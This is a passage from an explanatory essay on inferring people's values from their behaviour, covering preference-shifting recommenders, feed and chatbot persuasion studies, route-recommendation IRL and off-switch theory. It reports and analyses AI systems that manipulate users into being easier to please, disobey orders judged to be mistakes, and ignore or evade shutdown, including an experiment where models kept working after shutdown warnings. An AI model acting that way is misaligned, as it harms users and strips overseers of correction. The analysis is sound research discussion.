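| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
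| Long-term, with all three scores as its goal | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Someone who tested these recommenders only against users' current preferences would choose the second, which is the worst by both other standards. The third recommender's good scores are less impressive than they look because its training rewarded those same scores. Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, so the results show what can happen but don't measure how often.

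They suggest estimating such shifts from past records before releasing a recommender. In the simulation, their estimates rated the manipulative system too highly but still ranked it below the penalized one. The method needs a model of how preferences lead to choices, so with real people it would face all the difficulties of separating values from biases.

### Whose preferences should count?

If a program can change what people want, its designers have to decide which of a person's preferences it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight answers. In one example, a program can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at 100. The total is positive from the third round on, so a program that maximizes the sum of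 his ratings as he gives them would convert him.

Serving Bob's initial preferences avoids this, unless he already believes the theories when the program starts serving him. In that case, it would keep him believing them. Retraining might not help, because Bob would ask for more of the same each time someone asked what he wanted.

Initial preferences can fail in the opposite way too. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A program loyal to his ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there while he objected. All eight answers have costs:

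| Whose preferences count | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The program gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Objections along the way count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | Early views become locked in, or the person ends up like Derek |
| Those the person would have developed without the program | The program can't help anyone improve on them, and unwanted influence is still possible |
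| The person's at each moment, with a ban on changing how they develop | There may be almost nothing the program can do |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | Clickbait wins, and the program is less capable |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Every set the person could come to have, with none of them made worse off | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

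The last rule is the most cautious. Carroll and colleagues proposed it because people often want to be influenced, as when they use an educational program or a therapy chatbot in the hope of changing. But Bob's two sets of preferences conflict completely, so the rule forbids the program from doing anything for him.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story can reverse our verdict on Bob without changing the mathematics. If the story were about piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, Bob would dread the first lesson and later not want to miss one. So even a complete record of how a program changes someone's ratings can't show whether it should have changed them.

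### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983, Elster (2016) calls preferences "adaptive" when people adjust what they want to what they can get. In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He thinks so only because he expects never to have them, so his opinion can't justify keeping them from him. Someone who cares only about satisfying preferences would still see no loss in withholding them.

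A recommender could produce the same effect. If it stops showing Mara documentaries and she stops caring about them, her behavior will suggest that she has lost nothing. This is worse than an ordinary prediction error because the evidence that the recommender served her badly disappears as she adapts.

One can reply that people often adapt for good reasons. A dancer who can no longer perform after an injury may come to love teaching, and how that love began is no reason to dismiss it. Education also changes values, often by showing people things they couldn't have appreciated before. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish five ways preferences change: adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and deliberate choice. Any of these could produce the same viewing record for Mara.

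A plausible test is whether people still endorse a preference once they know how they came to have it. The dancer probably would, but the fox might not if he were given a grape. But a program that can change what Mara wants to watch may also be able to change what she endorses, so her approval is better evidence if she gives it before the program has influenced her.

### How large is the influence?

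In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to encourage users to go to sleep. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded sleep reminders, and for about a week the platform gave these videos a small boost between 1 and 5 a.m. in the feeds of a random 10% of users. The boost ended once a user had received one reminder. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign raised late-night use by 14.75% that week, and it was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

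Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing too little celebrity content to people who already liked it, and that the algorithm adjusted when those people's reactions to the reminders revealed this. As evidence, they note that the effect outlasted the boost and that users' feeds shifted toward related subjects such as games and anime. Books lost about 2.4% of their usual share.

The same pattern could arise if the campaign had started a late-night habit and the algorithm had then reinforced it. Users watched a larger share of what the feed offered in almost every category, which could mean that the videos suited them better or that they had become keener viewers. Either way, the algorithm would treat the extra viewing as evidence that its adjustment was correct. Determining whether users already had this taste or the platform created it would require independent evidence of what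 they liked before the campaign.

Feeds can also change opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important. There was no detectable effect on which party people identified with.

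Covert persuasion by a chatbot seems to be much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot they had built. After four ordinary weeks, one group's chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end:

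| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point shift could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. The chatbot had few openings to raise the subject. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it come up. But people whose earlier conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded, so brief mentions may not persuade much. The group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

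This is reassuring about one kind of influence. Velez and colleagues deliberately restrained the chatbot and didn't train it to be persuasive, and they expect even smaller effects on more polarized issues. A recommender, however, doesn't have to wait for a chance to influence someone, because everything it shows them is a form of exposure. It also doesn't have to argue against what they already think.

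The circularity damages a test more when the influence is stronger. If exposure closed 1% of the gap each week instead of 30%, Mara's taste would have moved only from 0.50 to 0.53 after ten weeks, and the test would still show that 0.8 was wrong. If separate experiments had shown that ten weeks of a feed can move a taste like hers by at most 0.03, and her taste now measured 0.79, it must have been at least 0.76 at the start. Such a limit would have to come from experiments on the same kind of influence and the same kind of preference, and results about views on basic income are a poor guide to tastes in video.

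### Tests that break the circle

The simplest remedy is to test the model against records of choices people made before the AI could influence them. Mara's earlier choices would show a taste of 0.5 and expose the error. But those choices may also reflect habit or the influence of other companies' algorithms, and Mara may have been wrong about what she would enjoy. *Preference Discovery*, an economics paper, models people who learn their preferences through experience. Their choices can stabilize while they still rank some options wrongly, because they learn nothing about options they don't try. If Mara had hardly ever watched a cooking video, 0.8 might have been a good forecast of what she would come to like.

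**Randomized holdouts** separate the program's influence from everything else that changes over time. The company randomly keeps some people off the program and compares them with its users. If the holdouts stay at 0.5 while users reach 0.79, the program has moved its users by 0.29. A more direct test would randomize the assumption, having the program assume 0.6 for some people and 0.4 for others. If both groups move toward what the program assumed about them, their later agreement with the assumption doesn't confirm it. Velez and colleagues did something similar when they randomly chose which side a chatbot would argue to people who started out neutral.

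Holdouts still need something to watch, and even a random feed, which Carroll and colleagues used in their simulations, influences people. *Constructive Alignment* suggests choosing a baseline to suit the purpose, such as a human tutor for an educational program, and then limiting how far and how fast the program may move someone's preferences away from that baseline. Holdouts can also pick up new tastes from friends who use the program, which would make its influence look smaller than it is. Even an accurate measure of influence can't show whether the users learned something or the program manipulated them.

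In the third design, a **withdrawal period**, the company turns the program off and watches what people do. If Mara soon goes back to 0.5, the program probably changed only her options or a weak habit. If she stays at 0.79, she may have a lasting habit or a real love of cooking.

Turning off a feed's algorithm can fail to reveal how it influenced users. Bocconi University describes an experiment during the 2020 US election in which researchers working with Meta switched off the algorithm for some Facebook users, whose political attitudes didn't measurably change. The algorithm may have had no influence, or its earlier influence may have lasted. The X experiment supports the second possibility, at least for X, because turning the algorithm on changed opinions more than turning it off did. The University of St.Gallen explains that users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm.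 Their chronological feeds still included those accounts, so turning the algorithm off did not restore the options they had started with.

If the change lasts, holdouts can help judge it. Researchers could show them how the program's users now spend their evenings, what those users gave up and how the change came about, then ask whether they would want the same for themselves. Because people were assigned at random, the holdouts are a reasonable stand-in for the users' earlier selves. The change is easier to defend if both groups approve than if only the users do. Holdouts may still reject something they would have loved after trying it, as Bob might with the piano.

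## What combination of evidence would justify acting on inferred values?

If people who had never used a program approved of how its users now live, that would count in the program's favor. It wouldn't show that the program had understood its users to begin with, or that it would understand anyone else. Every kind of evidence excludes some explanations for why an inferred reward looks right and leaves others open, so a company that wants a program to act on Mara's inferred values needs several kinds at once. Its strongest case would have seven premises:

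| Premise | Rival explanation it excludes | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The company has specified the target, such as Mara's considered judgment of her evenings | The reward matches something else, such as what she enjoys at the time | A forecast of what she will do |
| 2. The method recovers rewards that researchers assigned and therefore know | The method can't find a reward even in easy cases | Numbers that may predict behavior but have no proven link to anyone's reward |
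| 3. Independent evidence supports the method's assumptions about people's errors | Habit or a false belief explains what the method counts as a value | A range of possible rewards, one for each plausible account of her errors |
| 4. Measures with different weaknesses agree | A flaw in one kind of evidence produced the result | A single uncorroborated measure |
| 5. Changes that raise the inferred reward also bring people more of the target | The reward describes people well but is a bad thing to maximize | A description, useful for suggestions that she can ignore |
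| 6. The program did not produce the behavior in the test | The program made its own guess come true | Evidence about Mara as she is now, after the program's influence |
| 7. The program stays within the situations, actions and level of optimization that the company tested | The tests were sound but don't apply to what the program is doing now | A reason to run new tests |

If all seven were true, the best explanation of the evidence would be that the inferred reward is close enough to what Mara values for the program to act on it in the ways the company has tested. This wouldn't be proof, because the table lists only the rival explanations someone has thought of.

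### Can strong evidence make up for weak evidence?

Strong evidence of one kind usually can't justify acting on inferred values when another part of the case is weak. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) quotes the testing theorist Michael Kane's rule that strong evidence for one part of an argument doesn't compensate for weaknesses in the others. If Mara scrolls out of habit, the method's success with colored tokens in a laboratory doesn't show that it has inferred what she values, however often researchers repeat that result. For a similar reason, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns against averaging different kinds of evidence into one risk score, because the average could hide a serious weakness.

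The pieces of evidence also have to concern the same version of the method and the same target. Evidence about AI often comes from separate studies by different groups, and someone combines it into an argument later. One laboratory might test a method on students earning tokens. Another might compare a newer version with ratings of how people feel from moment to moment, and a company might run trials of a third version that ask people how they judge their year. Even if all three studies were sound, no single version would have passed every test, and the last two studies would have used different targets.

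Kane's rule applies to arguments that form a chain, though, and the seven premises don't quite form one. Suppose the company had run many randomized trials, and the changes that raised the inferred reward most had also improved the agreed outcome most. It could then make similar changes without knowing how much habit had contributed to the reward, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The company would still need an agreed outcome and a trustworthy way to measure it. If the program did something unlike the changes in the trials, the company would also have to rely on what it knew about the method and people's errors.

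### Recommending a route

Google Maps route recommendations are a good test case because the aim is narrow and mistakes do little harm. Barnes and colleagues (2023) used 110 million trips to estimate a reward with 360 million parameters in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. Their program recommends the route with the highest total reward.

The reported 16–24% improvement in "route quality" is an improvement in prediction. A recommended route counts as correct only if it exactly matches the one the traveler took. For driving worldwide, about 50% of trips were exact matches, up from about 43% with a simpler program that picked the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The 24% figure is for mopeds and scooters in a smaller region. For driving, a measure of overlap between recommended and actual routes rose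 only from 0.69 to 0.72, so many of the new exact matches probably replaced routes that were already nearly right.

If a driver took a slow road because she didn't know a faster one, her choice still counts as evidence for the slow road. The trips also came from people who were using navigation at the time, so Google's earlier recommendations may have influenced their routes. Part of the score could then reflect how well the new program learned to repeat the old directions.

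Some of the inferred reward has nothing to do with values. In Nottingham, the map wrongly listed a road as private because of a gate that never closes. People drove through anyway, and the model gave that stretch of road a large positive reward. The reward cancels an error in the map, so if someone corrected the map but kept the reward, the program would favor that road too much. In nine test cities, about half of the program's gain over the hand-tuned one came from giving every stretch of road its own reward, and those rewards can't carry over to roads outside the training data. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rewards don't reflect travelers' preferences.

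It can still be reasonable to use the recommendations. The average driving trip in the data took 13 minutes, so a bad route usually adds a few minutes, and a driver who dislikes it can leave it. Google could also test the recommendations directly by randomizing them and comparing travel times and complaints. The same evidence would be too weak for choosing an ambulance's route, and it omits the effect on people who live on a quiet street that becomes a shortcut.

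### Matching the evidence to the stakes

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* holds that no level of accuracy is enough for every use. How much evidence a program needs depends on what its makers claim, how bad its errors are, who suffers them, whether they are reversible, and what the alternatives are.

A small calculation shows why reversibility matters so much. Suppose an action gains G if the program is right about someone's values and loses L if it is wrong. Acting is better than doing nothing when the probability of being right is above:

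L / (G + L)

If a route saves two minutes when the program is right and wastes two when it is wrong, the program only needs to be more than 50% sure. Suppose instead that it is considering locking Mara's savings into a pension. This would gain her $1,000 if the program has understood her plans, but cost her $49,000 if she was about to buy a home. The program should then be at least 98% sure. If she could undo the decision for $1,000, the threshold would fall to 50%.

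An assistant that managed Mara's money, health and time for years would face many decisions like the pension. It would need all seven premises, while a route planner can do without some of them:

| Premise | Recommending a route | Managing money, health and time |
|---|---|---|
| Specified target | Easy, since travelers want to arrive by a route they are happy with | Hard, since someone has to weigh health against money and this year against later ones |
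| Recovery of known rewards | Helpful | Needed, with rewards that conflict or arrive late |
| Supported assumptions about error | Rough ones will do | Needed in each area, since people make different mistakes about money and health |
| Agreement among measures | A short survey after some trips | Needed, and repeatedly, as her life changes |
| Raising the reward raises the target | Quick to test | Needed, but some results take decades |
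| Behavior the program didn't produce | Available from people who drive without navigation | Needed, but soon scarce, because she rarely decides anything without the assistant |
| Staying within what was tested | Keep to the same region and type of vehicle | Hard, since a new job or an illness creates situations that nobody tested |

Time makes several of these harder. *Constructive Alignment* points out that a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. After five years, Mara's approval of her assistant might partly result from the assistant's influence on her.

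The company could divide the job into smaller ones and seek evidence for each. Paying regular bills and reminding her of appointments are about as easy to justify as recommending a route. But evidence for each small job doesn't justify the whole job, because a program good at saving money might cancel the gym membership that a program for her health relied on.

When several explanations of Mara's behavior remain credible, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends asking whether the same action would be justified under each. A bedtime reminder passes this test. If she scrolls out of habit, it helps her stop, and if she loves the videos, she can dismiss it in a second. Deleting the app fails the test because it helps only if she scrolls out of habit.

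### Can behavior ever be enough?

Some critics would say that no list of tests can justify acting on inferred values. *The Specification Trap* (2025) starts from the same point by Hume that Armstrong and Mindermann cited. Someone who picks A over B might be acting from a deep ethical commitment, on a whim, or strategically, to influence what the AI does later. The paper concludes that no number of choices can show what people ought to choose.

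*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that economists' usual corrections, such as discarding choices made under addiction, depend on outside judgments and can only remove obviously distorted preferences, not explain why someone holds the remaining ones. Smart and colleagues trace part of the problem to revealed preference theory, which they think AI researchers largely adopted without considering alternatives.

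One reply is to assume a normative framework openly and use behavior only to fill in the details. For instance, the company could assume that Mara's considered judgment is what counts, then try to estimate it. The critics are right that this assumption can't come from her behavior. But once Mara has said she cares more about sleep than videos, her behavior can show whether a reminder helps her sleep.

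*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on evaluating machine-learning models, supports the view that evidence can be enough for a limited use. In its account of validation, researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, work out what would have to be true for it to follow, look for evidence on both sides, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Broader conclusions need stronger conditions and more evidence. A company with good trials of bedtime reminders could conclude that its reminders help people who ask for them, and drop the claim that it knows what Mara values.

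The Danish study of car taxes shows how one model can support some conclusions better than others. According to Rawat and Rust, the model predicted that the tax change would raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Those two predictions could be right even if its prediction about people's welfare was wrong.

This seems the most defensible position, but a limited use tends to grow. A company whose reminder works will want to let it block the app, and then to let it decide when to block it. Each step may look too small to need a new trial, even though the first trial never tested what the final program would do.

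### Should a program stay unsure?

Others think certifying an inferred reward is the wrong aim, because a program should always remain uncertain about what people value so that it has a reason to let them correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a simple model. A robot aims to do whatever is best for a person, but it doesn't know how much a certain action is worth to her. It can take the action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either approve it or switch the robot off.

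Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the model's inventors. An assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user. By its estimate, the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that she wants the hotel, and in those cases its average value is 30. Otherwise she refuses, and the value is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is better than booking without asking because she prevents every booking that would have negative value to her.

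In general, if U is the value of the action and E stands for an average over what the robot believes, the gain from asking is:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a person before acting never makes a robot's expected outcome worse if the person always approves good actions and rejects bad ones. Asking improves the expected outcome whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value to the person gains nothing by asking, and if the person might make a mistake, it has a reason to disable its off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when people aren't fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about that value.

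Ignoring the person can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. They also warn that, although an overconfident robot is hard to correct, an underconfident one is ineffective, and becomes less effective the more actions it has to choose from.

### When the model of the person is wrong

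Neth points out that an assistant can't always rely on the answer it gets. It might mishear the user, and she might be deceiving herself or have strategic reasons for not saying what she wants. Suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. If the assistant believes that the hotel's value lies between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Asking stops being better once she answers wrongly more than about 1.2% of the time. The same calculation for the less confident assistant gives a much higher limit:

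| What the assistant believes about the hotel's value | Booking without asking | Asking, if she never errs | Highest error rate at which it still asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −40 and 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Between −10 and 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

Evidence that makes an assistant more confident about Mara's values also makes it quicker to treat her objections as mistakes, so validating the inferred values makes them harder for her to correct. If the assistant's confidence is justified, it may be right to treat her objections this way. But Neth notes that whether the confidence is justified depends on the assistant's initial beliefs, and that getting those right is presumably as hard as writing down the correct reward, which the model was supposed to avoid.

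*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that infer what a person wants from her orders and then decide whether to obey. A robot with an accurate model of her can do better than one that always obeys, because it can disregard her mistakes. But if its model leaves out something she cares about, it disobeys too often and can do worse than the obedient robot. Suppose Mara's assistant knows that she cares about money and sleep but has no concept of friendship. When she tells it to book a late dinner with a friend, it treats the order as a mistake, because the dinner would leave her with less money and less sleep for no benefit it can recognize.

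In the simulations, including irrelevant features was much safer than omitting important ones, because the extra features made the robot more obedient and it still learned what mattered. The paper also suggests detecting an incomplete model by having the robot obey every order for a trial period while checking how often its model can explain each order considered alone. If the model can't do this almost always, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

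A simple programming error can be worse. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a safe action is worth 1 to a person and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. In one system out of ten, a plus sign has replaced a minus sign, so the system calculates the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. It takes the risky action whatever she tells it, and ignores a request to shut down, because it assigns no probability to a bad outcome. She loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers her average outcome by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9 to that average, so she would be better off without the system.

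If the programmers instead force the system to shut down on request, she can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it disobeys. Her average result is then 0.9. This works only if the system can't avoid the shutdown button, and in another version of the example it finds a way to do so. Carey concludes that theorems about uncertain robots are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

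Even a perfectly rational user can misjudge a proposal if the assistant knows things that she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that asks another AI agent for code to delete some files, then checks it. Only the assistant knows whether the code suits an old or a new operating system, and only the user knows which system she has. If the assistant always asks her before running the code, the average result is 1. If it runs the old-system code without asking and asks only about the new-system code, which could crash her computer, the average is 1.75. An assistant that sees all of Mara's accounts would often know things that she doesn't. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a value-learning system will shut down when it should if four conditions hold, one of which is that it knows everything the person has observed.

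In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic about the most dangerous cases. An urgent request to stop is itself evidence that something is badly wrong, so a system that cares even moderately about what people want should usually comply. In an experiment Thorstad discusses, three leading models usually kept working after being warned that they were about to be shut down. In a follow-up, the resistance disappeared once the instructions explained how to comply.

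But Mara's assistant would more often fail in ways that gave her no reason to switch it off. If it gradually made her easier to please, she would have no complaint. Neth notes that a willingness to be switched off doesn't prevent this. An off switch is still worth having, preferably one that works whatever the assistant believes about her values, but it can't replace evidence that those beliefs are right.

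### Who decides that the evidence is enough?

A company that profits from an assistant has a reason to find its own evidence convincing. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes dividing the responsibility. The developer would provide evidence of what the system can do and where it fails. The organization using it, such as a bank or a clinic, would have to show that this evidence applies to its own customers or patients. A separate assessor would then judge whether the evidence supports the claimed use. Where possible, they would agree on the standard before testing begins, drawing on what the people affected know about the consequences of mistakes.

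An assistant that only gives advice may need little more than honest labeling. Nobody demands this kind of evidence from accountants or personal trainers, who also act on guesses about what their clients want. Mara is free to take bad advice from a person, so perhaps she should be free to take it from a program. But an accountant who misreads Mara affects only her, while one program could misread millions of people in the same way on the same day. It could also make thousands of small decisions for each of them without their noticing.

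Mara needs an assessor to check whether a method recovers known rewards, but the assessor can't tell her how much sleep a good evening is worth. She should choose the target, say which of her own choices she regards as mistakes, and decide which matters the assistant must always bring to her. If the assistant's decisions affect other people, such as when it manages money she shares with a partner, they need a say too. Ideally, she would make these choices before the assistant has had time to influence her, and occasionally review them after a few weeks without it.
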